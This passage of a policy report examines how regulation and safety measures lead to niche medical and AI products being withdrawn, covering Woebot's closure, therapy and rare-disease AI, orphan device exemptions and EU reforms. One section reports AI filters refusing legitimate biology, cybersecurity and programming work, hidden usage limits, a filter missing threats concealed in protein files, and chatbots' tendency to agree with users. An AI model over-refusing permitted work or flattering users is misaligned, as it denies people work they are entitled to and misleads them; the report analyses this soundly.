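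These pauses had little effect on existing products, which could keep using older models. They affected specialised uses for which only the new model would have been good enough. The delays were also short compared with those under medical device law. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, whereas NuMED expected to wait 18 to 24 months for a decision on its heart catheter.

A company can also withhold a model from one region. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* reports that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Every European firm that had planned to build on the model lost that option, regardless of what its product was for or how few customers it had.

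A certified product is in greater danger when the supplier retires the model version it uses. A developer that tested and certified its tool with that version must move to another, at a time the supplier chooses, and may need a new assessment. A firm that can download a model and run it on its own computers avoids this problem, because the supplier cannot switch off its copy, but it may have to accept a less capable model.

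### Refusals of legitimate research

Filters are the best-documented form of indirect loss. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions. A separate AI system checked each request and sent those it flagged to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could have given significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that a more precise filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

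In August, Anthropic reduced these diversions by about 85%. Patients could again ask about laboratory results and symptoms, but requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to Opus 5. The company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Opus 5 still answers, so a researcher loses the difference between the two models. That may be nothing for a routine question, but a specialised tool that works only with the stronger model could become useless. The filter is meant to reduce the danger of a biological attack, which the net risk formula counts as a harm to outsiders. That danger could outweigh a great deal of lost research.

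It is less clear how much protection the filters provide. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of AI models and the software that lets them carry out tasks. The models refused a significant share of routine, legitimate biology tasks but failed to recognise many concealed threats. One reason is that refusals tend to depend on the wording of a request, so a model may refuse a harmless task that contains an alarming word but accept a dangerous one hidden in a protein structure file. Such a filter blocks useful work without reliably blocking the most dangerous work, and critics see the same weakness in compliance costs.

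Other reports are more anecdotal. SC Media describes complaints that Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.7 blocked work in structural biology, cybersecurity teaching materials and even ordinary programming. Users who were not blocked had no reason to complain, so the complaints do not show how common the problem was.

The company behind Fable 5 also limited the model's use for developing advanced language models, at first without telling users. After researchers objected, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible and apologised that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Hidden limits are particularly bad for small developers, who may spend weeks looking for a fault in their product when the cause is a filter.

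Filters flag requests by subject, so they can affect large groups of users as well as small ones. Correcting a filter takes about the same work however many users it affects. To reduce false alarms from its filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules, consulted experts, prepared new training data, and retrained and tested the system. A company will do this sooner for millions of people with health questions than for forty researchers who study one snake toxin. Those researchers face much the same problem as the hospitals that bought 60 catheters a year.

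### Laws with compute and revenue thresholds

Some AI laws apply only to developers above a certain size, to spare small ones. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators revised to resemble the Californian law, also focuses on the largest developers.

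Thresholds like these keep direct compliance costs manageable. If compliance cost 5 million dollars a year, a developer just above the revenue threshold would spend about 1% of its revenue on it, too little to justify abandoning a successful model. A small firm that uses the model to interpret scans for a rare disease has no duties under these laws.

The small firm still depends on how the large developer responds. SB 53 allows fines of up to a million dollars if a large developer breaks its own published safety plan, so releasing a model that fails the plan's tests becomes legally risky. Because some duties apply to each new model or major revision, developers also have a reason to offer fewer versions, and they would probably drop the least used ones first. The pressure is mild for now because neither law requires government approval before a release, and both companies attributed their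 2026 pauses to their own safety standards. A stricter law that required tests before release would make such delays more common, and a revenue threshold would not protect the firms downstream.

### Conditions that make withdrawal likely

No single condition is enough, but a developer is likely to withdraw an AI system, or never launch it, when several of these apply:

- The system needs an outside assessment, especially if its developer could previously certify it alone.
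- Its margin over the life of the certificate is smaller than the cost of assessment and upkeep. A free product fails this test with any number of users.
- The developer has no quality management system yet and no other products to share the cost of one.
- Existing records can't show that the system works, and there are too few patients or users for an affordable study.
- It needs frequent changes that nobody can specify in advance, and each one may require a new assessment.
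- The regulated feature is the reason people use it, so the developer can't remove that feature and sell the rest.
- Its buyers do not value a certificate enough to pay more for it.
- It runs on another company's model, which that company may retire, and no other model does the job well enough.
- Its subject resembles something dangerous, such as virology or hacking, and its users are too few for the model's developer to adjust a filter for them.

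## What takes the place of a withdrawn AI system, and the effect on risk

After a developer withdraws an AI system, its users may see a human expert, return to an older tool, ask a general chatbot that nobody approved for the purpose, run an openly available model on their own computers, or go without. In the net risk formula, the harm with the substitute is the average across all these users. The table shows the calculation, using invented numbers throughout, for a tool that has 10,000 users a year and harms 10 in every 1,000.

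| Substitute | Users | Harmed per 1,000 | People harmed before | People harmed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Older tool | 1,500 | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| General chatbot | 5,000 | 14 | 50 | 70 |
| Open model run privately | 500 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Nothing | 2,000 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 19.5 | 100 | 195 |

The withdrawal nearly doubles total harm, and most of the increase falls on the fifth of users who have no substitute. If those users also turned to the general chatbot, total harm would be 143 instead of 195, even though the chatbot is more dangerous than the withdrawn tool. Forecasters therefore need to estimate both how many people would choose each substitute and how good each one is. For therapy chatbots and rare-disease diagnosis, researchers have started to measure how good the substitutes are.

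### Why Woebot closed

Woebot was a chatbot that guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as questioning a negative thought. It launched in 2017 and mostly followed rules written by its designers instead of generating its own text. In an early trial, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, students who used it for two weeks became less depressed than students who received only information. Its maker, Woebot Health (2024), reported 1.5 million users by October 2024. That is too many for a niche product, but Woebot is one of the few specialised AI systems whose maker has publicly blamed a safety regulator for its closure.

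The company shut the app down on 30 June 2025. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reports that the founder, Alison Darcy, attributed this to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. These had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, and the FDA had no guidance on testing products based on language models. Darcy also told STAT that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it (*Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025). More than a year later, the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI.

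Her explanation is credible but incomplete. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the FDA had not authorised any mental health chatbot by November 2026, so Woebot had operated for eight years without authorisation. The company probably needed authorisation to sell Woebot as a medical treatment, as it planned to do with a programme for depression after childbirth. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) records that in 2021 the FDA gave this programme "breakthrough" status, which allows a faster review.

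The company had trouble producing the evidence. One randomised trial of the programme stopped after seven patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic*. The company also cancelled *A Six-Month Prospective Follow-Up Study of WB001*, and the only reason in the trial registry is "Internal company decision". *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) tested a version for new mothers on 267 people instead of the planned 450, because the company ended recruitment early. Among the 97 who had symptoms of depression at the start, scores improved by 0.7 points on a 24-point scale with Woebot and not at all on the waiting list. In a group this small, that difference could easily be chance, and a regulator would have had good reason to ask for more evidence.

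Competition also contributed to Woebot's closure. *The Woebot Obituary*, a blog post, quotes Darcy as telling STAT that the new wave of conversational AI had "hastened" it. Anyone could open a general chatbot, whereas Woebot users needed an access code from a healthcare provider, employer or other partner, according to its App Store page. Woebot Labs had raised 123 million dollars, according to Refractor's *Therapy shock*, so it could once have paid for a large trial, but by 2025 an authorised version might not have earned back the cost. Cheaper authorisation could have kept Woebot going for longer, but nobody can tell whether it would have survived.

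Darcy kept nine people to work on a new product that the FDA would not regulate. The authorisation requirement may therefore have led the company to switch from a product it was testing in trials to one that needs less evidence.

Some developers close their therapy chatbots because they worry about safety. The founder of Yara, a smaller app, told Fortune (2025) that making language models safe for this purpose was "too big for a small startup to tackle". His company had also run out of money, but his doubts made him reluctant to ask an interested investor for more. If he was right about the danger, Yara's closure may have reduced risk.

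### General chatbots in place of therapy apps

No published study appears to have followed Woebot's users after the closure, but for many of them a human therapist was not a realistic substitute. A New Jersey health system had offered the app to patients who were waiting to see one. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites average waits of more than three months for mental health services and an estimate that 58% of people with clinical-level problems seek no professional help.

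After Woebot closed, people could still use general chatbots. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO. But *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems, reports that people often raise such problems with a chatbot they already use for everyday questions or writing. Many would have done so even if Woebot had stayed open, so GAO's figure does not measure how many people switched from Woebot to a general chatbot.

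Kuta and colleagues compared the two kinds of chatbot directly. They randomly assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, a specialised therapy app, to ChatGPT, or to no chatbot for three weeks. Relative to no chatbot, depression scores fell by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot did significantly better than the other on any measure. However, with 44 people in one chatbot group and 60 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of more than about half a standard deviation, which is larger than either chatbot's effect on depression. The result makes a very large advantage for ChatMind unlikely, but ChatMind could still be better by a useful amount.

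People were also more likely to keep using ChatGPT. In that group, 62% completed all nine sessions, compared with 39% in the ChatMind group, although ten minutes of free conversation is easier than a structured session.

Specialisation made more difference for a narrower problem. In *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, Jackson, Yeates and colleagues (2026) assigned 105 people with tinnitus (persistent ringing in the ears) to Tinnibot, a chatbot designed for the condition, to Woebot, or to a waiting list. Both chatbots reduced anxiety and depression, but only Tinnibot reduced distress about tinnitus by a clinically meaningful amount. The participants knew which app they had and rated their own symptoms, which may have favoured Tinnibot. Even so, the result suggests that a general product can replace a niche product's help with common problems but still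 fail to do what people chose the niche product for.

People who don't replace a withdrawn therapy chatbot lose a moderate benefit on average. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools ten studies with 1,301 participants and finds that such chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations. In eight studies of anxiety, they had no measurable effect.

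The most serious danger is that a chatbot fails to recognise a crisis, one of the hazards a speaker raised at an FDA advisory meeting. A specialised app can include safeguards against this. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Campellone, Flom and colleagues, describes a version of Woebot in which a filter checked each message for signs that the user intended to hurt someone. If the filter flagged a message, the app did not send it to the language model and offered the user helpline numbers instead. Reviewers read all 2,207 replies the model generated for 81 people over two weeks and found no breach of the safety rules, though the reviewers worked for the company.

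GAO notes that general chatbots tend to agree with their users and reinforce their views, and that some protections developers added after cases of self-harm may not work. But a specialised label does not guarantee better protection. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) describes an app that people treated as a therapist although it was not designed for suicide prevention, which made its chief executive nervous. *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (Information for Practice) reports that another specialised chatbot, Therabot, reduced symptoms over eight weeks in a trial, but a person monitored every exchange and stepped in when a reply was harmful. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how safe Therabot would be without supervision.

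These trials can't show which kind of chatbot is safer in a crisis. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents, but zero among 60 ChatGPT users is consistent with a true rate of up to 5%. They also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and the Woebot trial excluded people who had recently attempted suicide. If a general chatbot seriously harmed 2 in every 10,000 users and a specialised one harmed 1, the general one would harm 150 more people among 1.5 million users. A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably.

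### AI for diagnosing rare diseases

People with a rare disease wait five or six years on average for a diagnosis. In June 2026, two research groups published specialised AI systems meant to shorten the wait. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RaDaR, an openly available model trained on about 154,000 real and artificial cases. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes liteOdyssey, which leaves a general model unchanged but gives it a written procedure based on how specialists reason, along with tools for searching medical databases.

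| Test | Specialised system | General model | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published cases with early, vague signs; right disease in the top five (Chen and colleagues) | 42.5% | 38.4% | 4.1 |
| Patient records from a Beijing hospital; right disease in the top five (Chen and colleagues) | 66.9% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Public test cases; right disease ranked first (Nguyen and colleagues) | 59.3% | 26.5% | 32.8 |
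| Patients whom standard tests had failed to diagnose; right disease ranked first (Nguyen and colleagues) | 20.4% | 16.7% | 3.7 |

The 33-point gap probably exaggerates what a patient would lose, because the general model had to answer from memory, whereas a doctor could let a general chatbot search the web. Among the hardest patients, the specialised system ranked the right disease first for only 37 more in every 1,000. All these general models are also older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap may have changed.

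The loss is greater for the rarest diseases. On the cases with early signs, RaDaR led the next best model by 1.1 points for diseases that affect 1 to 5 people in 10,000, and by 6.9 points for those that affect one in a million.

Specialists remain the best substitute for patients who can reach them. The patients in the last row of the table came from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme whose experts eventually diagnosed all of them. liteOdyssey, which was given only a description of each patient, ranked the experts' diagnosis first for a fifth of them.

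Chen and colleagues also compared RaDaR with doctors at two specialist hospitals, using the records of 113 patients. In 61% of cases the right disease appeared on RaDaR's list before the doctors first recorded a suspicion of it, and in 13% it never appeared. The comparison favors RaDaR, because it could name up to ten diseases at each visit and nobody had to investigate the wrong ones. Its average lead over the doctors was 1.9 months. The doctors first suspected the disease 46 months after symptoms began, and 40 of those months passed before the patients reached the specialist hospital. RaDaR might save much more time in ordinary clinics, but the study did not test it there.

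In a randomised trial with doctors from 28 hospitals, those who had RaDaR as well as the internet were 21 percentage points more accurate than those who had only the internet. Each doctor had five cases, so RaDaR added about one correct diagnosis per doctor. This is a fair estimate of what is lost without RaDaR if the doctor's only alternative is a web search. Judging by the table, the loss is probably much smaller for a doctor who would otherwise ask a general model.

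The ranking of substitutes can change quickly. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) cites research in which OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o did worse than Exomiser, an older program, when given only coded lists of symptoms. In one of Chen and colleagues' 2026 tests with such lists, a general model from OpenAI beat RaDaR and all the older programs.

Hospitals can also download RaDaR and keep running it themselves if its developers stop supporting it. liteOdyssey's written procedure works with open models too. On one set of cases, the smallest model that Nguyen and colleagues tried ranked the right disease first 57.2% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the much larger GPT-5.4. On another set, the figures were 40.3% and 58.6%, and the smaller model sometimes got stuck in a loop without finishing. A private copy keeps patients' data inside the hospital, but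 no manufacturer collects reports of its errors or warns other hospitals.

A tool for diagnosing rare diseases can also harm patients who don't have one. *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization* (2026) reports that even advanced models for this purpose cannot tell common diseases from rare ones. A clinic that used such a model on every patient with a headache could send many of them for unnecessary tests, and withdrawing the model would prevent this.

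### When removing a product with few users lowers risk

The case for keeping niche products depends on the assumption that few users means little harm. That is true of a heart catheter, which can injure only the patients who receive it, but not of products where a single misuse can harm people who never use them.

A specialised biology model might help 200 researchers develop treatments for a rare disease but could also help someone create a dangerous pathogen. Having only 200 legitimate users does little to reduce the number of deaths that could follow, because it would take only one malicious user, or one thief who copies the model, to cause them.

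The harm to outsiders that a withdrawal prevents each year is

E = p × D × a

Here p is the yearly chance that someone uses the model to cause an outbreak, D is the number of deaths if that happens, and a is the share of the danger that the withdrawal removes. As an invented example, suppose that D is 100,000, that a is one half because the attacker might succeed with another model, and that two more patients die each year because research is slower without the model.

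| Yearly chance of an outbreak (p) | Expected deaths among outsiders prevented | Extra deaths among patients | Net change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 2 | +1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 2 | +1.5 |
| 1 in 25,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 2 | −48 |

Withdrawing the model raises total risk if the chance of an outbreak is below 1 in 25,000 a year and lowers it if the chance is higher. If the model had ten times as many legitimate users and saved 20 patients a year, the threshold would be 1 in 2,500. For a danger of this kind, having few users strengthens the case for removal, because removal harms fewer patients while protecting outsiders just as much.

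The result is just as sensitive to a, the share of the danger that withdrawal removes. If anyone can download a similar model, a might be only 1%, and the result would change sign at 1 in 500. Withdrawal could even increase the danger if it led researchers to share private copies that lack the developer's filters and usage records.

Nobody has measured p, D or a for a specialised biology model, or how many patients would die because research slowed down. Estimates of p could reasonably differ by a factor of a thousand, which is enough to change the answer. Of the four, a is probably the easiest to study. Testers could compare how far people get on a harmless stand-in task with the model and with the tools that would remain if it were withdrawn.

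A niche AI system can also repeat the same error for every user. If two doctors each miss 5% of cases independently, a second opinion reduces the share missed to 0.25%. If both rely on the same model, they will tend to miss the same cases, and the second opinion adds little. When every specialist centre in Europe uses the same tool for a rare disease, one flaw can affect nearly every patient there with that disease. This is a reason to remove the tool if the doctors would go back to their own judgement. If they would all turn to the same general model instead, they would still share its errors, and across many more diseases.

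Small samples make such flaws hard to find, and frequent updates make the samples smaller. If a tool has 200 users a year and its developer replaces the model every six months, each version serves about 100 people. Even if none of them is harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as 3%. A regulator might tolerate that uncertainty for a diagnostic tool whose errors a doctor can catch, because the patients would otherwise have nothing. The same lack of incidents is almost no evidence that the biology model is safe, because even with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an outbreak each year, there would usually be none in decades of use.

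## Exemptions and cheaper forms of proof for small markets

A regulator that wants to keep niche products on sale can ask for less evidence before a product goes on sale, lower the cost of compliance or allow more time. It can also supervise a product closely at first and loosen that supervision as results come in. Each remedy works only if it addresses the reason the manufacturer was about to withdraw. For example, lower fees do not help a firm that cannot find enough patients for a trial.

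### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The United States has the longest experience with reduced evidence requirements. Congress created the Humanitarian Device Exemption in 1990, and the FDA approved the first device under it in 1997. The manufacturer must show that the device poses no unreasonable risk and that its probable benefit outweighs the risk of harm, but does not have to prove that the device is effective.

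The EU had nothing similar until June 2024, when the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities chaired by the Commission, published *Clinical evaluation of orphan medical devices*.

| | US exemption | EU guidance |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition each year | At most 8,000 (fewer than 4,000 until 2016) | At most 12,000 |
| Same limit per million inhabitants | About 24 | About 27 |
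| Alternatives | No comparable device with ordinary approval | Existing options insufficient, or a clinical benefit expected over them |
| Proof before sale | Probable benefit | The usual legal requirements, but limited clinical data can be enough |
| Conditions of use | A hospital's ethics board or a similar committee must agree | Users must learn how limited the data are, and the manufacturer must collect more |
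| Price | No profit, with exceptions | No limit |
| Legal force | Statute | Non-binding guidance |

Few manufacturers have used the American route. The FDA approved fewer than 100 devices this way in the route's first 25 years, or less than four a year. The ban on profit is one likely reason. Congress lifted it, up to a yearly number of units, for children's devices in 2007 and for some adult devices in 2012. But a company still has to pay for a study first, and even a small study can cost too much. In the earlier example of a device for 60 newborns a year, cutting the trial from 392 patients to 50 saves more than 3 million euros. The remaining 500,000 euros is over 40 times what the device earns in a year at a margin of 200 euros per device.

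Weak evidence can also let a harmful treatment through. In 2005 the FDA granted the exemption to Wingspan, a stent that holds open narrowed arteries in the brain, after a study of 45 patients. Two of the 44 who received the stent (4.5%) had a stroke or died within 30 days, but with so few patients the true rate could have been as high as 15%. A randomised trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2011 stopped early, after 451 patients, because 14.7% of those with the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those on medicines alone.

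The trial also enrolled patients who did not meet the conditions of the exemption, so it does not prove that the original approval was wrong. In 2012 the FDA restricted the stent to people who had had at least two strokes despite treatment. In a later study of 152 such patients, 2.6% had a stroke or died within three days of the procedure. The exemption may have suited the small group for which the FDA granted it. But doctors had good reason to think the stent would work for other patients too, and it took six years for anyone to learn that it did not.

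The EU guidance relies even more on follow-up after the sale. A manufacturer must explain why it cannot reasonably obtain more data beforehand and commit to a follow-up study. If it doesn't do the study, the notified body can withdraw the certificate, but patients would then lose the device, so the threat is not very credible when they have no alternative. Neither the Commission nor the notified bodies appear to publish a count of the devices certified on limited data, so it is hard to tell whether the guidance has kept any on the market.

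The guidance would not have saved Balt's balloon or Cook's stent, because a device qualifies only if its manufacturer claims it is for the rare condition, and doctors used both products off-label.

Diagnostic tests have since received their own guidance, as RAPS's *MDCG shares guidance on clinical evidence for orphan in vitro diagnostics* reports. This fills a gap in the guidance on evidence, but manufacturers must still pay the other costs of certification, and a test for a disease with a few hundred patients may never sell enough to cover them.

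### Lower fees and shared costs

The manufacturer in the earlier example needs to sell 250 units a year to break even. Suppose notified bodies had to halve their fees. If fees were the manufacturer's only cost, it would need to sell 125. But if nearly three quarters of its cost is staff pay, as in MedTech Europe's survey, it would still need to sell about 219. The device with 60 sales a year would disappear in either case.

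Someone also has to cover the cost when small manufacturers pay lower fees. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several governments feared mandatory discounts would hurt the finances of notified bodies. Some notified bodies are small firms themselves. A body that loses money on every small client could raise its prices for other clients or take a long time to answer small clients' enquiries.

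Public money avoids this problem. The evidence required would stay the same, so patients would lose no protection. The device with 60 sales falls short by 38,000 euros a year. If 300 devices in the EU had the same shortfall (an invented number), covering all of them would cost 11.4 million euros a year. Choosing which devices to fund would be difficult, because any manufacturer can say that it is about to withdraw a product. The authority would have to inspect the manufacturer's accounts and ask doctors whether they would miss the product. Joint purchasing by hospitals would be a better test of demand, because the hospitals that need the device would commit to a price that keeps it on sale.

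Manufacturers can also share the cost of evidence. If hospitals across Europe recorded the results of every procedure on a newborn's heart in one register, each manufacturer could use it instead of paying for its own follow-up study. A register that cost 100,000 euros a year and served ten devices would cost 10,000 euros a year per device. Had such a register existed earlier, it would also have recorded the decades of experience with older catheters that nobody wrote down. But a company gains little by starting a register that its competitors can use free of charge, so hospitals or governments would have to start it.

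The AI Act relies mainly on relief for small firms. They can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and assessment fees must take account of a firm's size and market. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, reports that the July 2026 amendment extended such support to "small mid-caps", which EU policy defines as companies with fewer than 750 employees. This should help small firms that have only one product, since those products seem most at risk under the Act. But the relief also goes to small firms whose products have millions of users, and it doesn't cover a large company that is thinking of dropping a niche product. DePuy and Stryker would not have qualified for such relief when they gave up their thumb and wrist prostheses.

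Each member state must also set up at least one regulatory sandbox, in which a developer tests a system under an authority's supervision. The amendment moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. According to Lewis Silkin, the Commission's AI Office may also open a sandbox for the whole EU, with priority for small firms, start-ups and small mid-caps. A developer that follows the authority's guidance in good faith does not risk a fine under the Act, and it can use the authority's report as evidence in its conformity assessment.

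A sandbox mainly reduces uncertainty about what evidence the authority expects, which Melvin and colleagues identified as a serious problem for device manufacturers. The developer learns this before spending money on the wrong kind of evidence, but still needs the assessment afterwards. Sandboxes also have limited capacity because supervision takes a lot of officials' time. The British medicines regulator's sandbox for medical AI, AI Airlock, took five products in its first round. If every EU country managed five a year, they would help 135 developers a year.

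### More time and special permits

Extensions kept legacy devices on sale while notified bodies caught up. Critics usually object that delay rewards firms that did not prepare. Based on median figures, a manufacturer that certified its device on time pays 50,000 euros a year. A competitor that relied on the extension from May 2024 to the end of 2028 could postpone up to 230,000 euros of these costs, and avoid most of them by dropping the device when the extension ends. After several extensions, a firm may reasonably expect another and wait again.

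The EU partly addressed this objection in 2023 by limiting the extension to firms that applied for certification in time. This excluded firms that had done nothing, but also firms that could not afford to apply, which were the most likely to have niche products. The French Sénat instead saw the repeated delays as increasingly clear evidence that the 2017 rules were unsuitable. It cites a Commission figure that 60% of health professionals faced a risk of shortages between 2022 and 2024, when the EU was already granting extensions.

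Derogations are more precise, because a national authority can grant one for a particular device if this serves public health or the health of patients, while the ordinary rules continue to apply to everything else. But each derogation requires its own paperwork, however few patients use the device. Gewillig described permissions for the Rashkind balloon that each covered one country for six months. At that rate, covering all 27 member states would take 54 applications a year. The Commission can extend a national permission to the whole EU, but only in exceptional cases and for a limited time.

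Hospitals in small countries are likely to do worst under this system. A specialist centre in Germany has lawyers and enough patients to justify an application, but a hospital in Malta that needs the balloon once every few years will probably not learn that it needs permission until a baby is already ill.

### The Commission's reform proposal

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to both device regulations that combine several of these remedies. An expert panel would decide whether a device counts as an orphan device. Manufacturers of orphan devices could get advice from the panel, lower fees and a faster "rolling" review, in which the notified body examines each part of the file as soon as it is ready. Orphan devices approved under the old directives could stay on sale after the transition ends, subject to conditions. This would give them roughly the protection the United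 States gave all existing devices in 1976.

For in-house tests, the proposal would delete the equivalence clause and reduce the documentation for accredited laboratories. A hospital could also transfer a test to another hospital if patients' health or safety justified it. The BioMed Alliance welcomes this because more patients could benefit from new tests, and says that hospitals do not intend to compete with commercial products. Transfer could rescue a test that only one laboratory still makes. But if that laboratory supplied 30 hospitals that each ran the test 40 times a year, it would supply 1,200 tests a year without the certificate a company would need. It is not obvious at what point the ban on industrial-scale production would apply.

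Most of the proposal applies to all products, whatever the size of their market. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and some software would move to a lower risk class. Notified bodies would examine fewer technical files for medium-risk devices and could replace site visits with remote audits. They would audit firms with no safety problems only every two years. Manufacturers could rely more easily on data from an equivalent device. Unannounced inspections would require a specific reason.

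The last two changes would loosen rules that the EU introduced after its worst device failures. Manufacturers of metal hips had relied on claims of equivalence. PIP's staff knew when inspectors were coming and hid the industrial silicone before they arrived. An inspection that had to wait for suspicion would have come too late for most of PIP's patients.

The Commission estimates that the reform would save more than 3 billion euros a year. It made no impact assessment, arguing that its targeted changes had no viable alternatives and that an assessment was unsuitable "in terms of timing and efficiency". It therefore published no comparison of the injuries the simpler rules might cause with those they might prevent by keeping devices available. In the earlier worked example, exempting the ten small products led to one injury a year, while abandoning the rule for the ninety large ones would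 lead to 450. The case for loosening the rules for all products depends mostly on the effect on the large ones, and the disappearance of catheters for newborns doesn't support that part of the case.

Companies and business associations made 260 of the 427 submissions to the Commission's consultation, while non-governmental organisations made 36 and a consumer organisation made one. The companies' complaints may still be true, but few respondents spoke for patients who might be injured by a badly checked implant.

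The EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, supported simplification on condition that it fully protected patients and did not create new differences between notified bodies. According to the June progress report, several governments saw gaps in the proposed rules and worried about the combined effect of simplifications that might each be harmless alone. With fewer files, fewer audits and less frequent safety reports, each check might miss a few more faults, and the next check would be less likely to catch them.

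The governments generally supported the special route for orphan devices, and some wanted to extend it to other categories, such as children's devices. Extending it to children's devices would cover the smallest size of a breathing tube, which serves few patients but does not treat a rare condition. It could also cover a popular children's thermometer, so the route would need a limit on sales as well as on age.

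EU governments had not agreed on a common position by June. Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices* reports that Greece wanted one quickly to reassure the market and prevent shortages, while the Czech Republic asked for more detail on sandboxes and expert groups. Parliament's public health committee has since approved its own version, which largely keeps the Commission's text with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica reported that the full Parliament was due to vote in December, sooner than the Council had expected in June. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text, so manufacturers with a deadline at the end of 2027 may have to decide about their niche products before they know the new rules.

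The proposal would also take medical devices out of the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly, and let the Commission write AI requirements into device law instead. Several governments favoured this in June. The July amendment to the AI Act only provided waivers where the two laws overlap, which leaves small developers with more to work out themselves.

### Split markets and outgrown limits

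An exemption for products with few users gives companies a reason to understate the size of their markets. A manufacturer whose device could help 60,000 people a year might describe five groups of 12,000 and apply for five exemptions. To prevent this, the FDA asks why the device would be unsuitable for everyone else with the disease. The manufacturer can point to a toxic coating that only the sickest patients should risk, for example, but not to its wish to stay under the limit.

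Splitting is easier with software. A developer could sell one model as ten diagnostic tools for ten rare diseases, each with 5,000 patients. Every tool would stay within the limit, although a flaw in the model could affect 50,000 people. Regulators could prevent this by counting the patients for all tools that use the same model, but a developer with ten genuine rare-disease tools would lose the exemption for all of them. A fairer rule would require full evidence once for the shared model and allow limited evidence for what is specific to each disease.

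Sometimes a market proves too large for the exemption even though no one has manipulated the rules. In 2000 and 2002 the FDA granted humanitarian exemptions to two devices that close a small opening between the heart's upper chambers, through which a blood clot can pass and cause a stroke. The exemptions covered people who had suffered another stroke despite taking medicine. About a quarter of adults have such an opening, and by 2006 the FDA had concluded that well over 4,000 Americans a year met the description. The manufacturers gave up both exemptions that October.

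Doctors could still close the opening with similar devices approved for other heart defects, and many did. This made it harder to recruit patients for the trials needed to settle whether closing it helped, because patients who wanted the procedure could have it without risking being assigned to the comparison group. One trial took eight years to enrol 980 people. A trial of a later version of one of the two devices found no significant benefit. The other device did reduce strokes, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2016. The limit had removed both devices at once, regardless of merit, and the useful one went without approval for ten years.

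Losing the exemption all at once also discourages growth. A manufacturer with 7,900 patients may turn away the next few hundred if supplying them would require it to fund a large trial. Obligations that grow with sales avoid this. If a manufacturer paid 50 euros per device towards independent follow-up of patients, it would contribute 3,000 euros a year at 60 sales and a million at 20,000, so the evidence would improve as more people were exposed to the risk.

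Authorities would need reliable sales figures for such a scheme. Catheter sales are a poor guide to who was treated, because doctors often use catheters off-label. AI developers that run their own systems can count every use, but the developer of an open model gets no usage data when a hospital runs it on its own computer.

### Oversight that loosens as evidence accumulates

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment without a doctor's visit. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that checks a weekly sample ("Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

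This design is attractive for niche products because much of the safety cost depends on use. If checking each result takes 20 euros' worth of a physician's time, supervising a tool with 60 patients a year costs 1,200 euros a year, compared with 50,000 euros for the certificate in the earlier example. A specialist's review at 200 euros per result would cost 12,000 euros a year, which a product that earns 200 euros per patient could just about cover. Small products would stay under full supervision for longer, since a tool with 60 patients a year takes 20 months to reach its 100th patient and more than eight years to reach its 500th.

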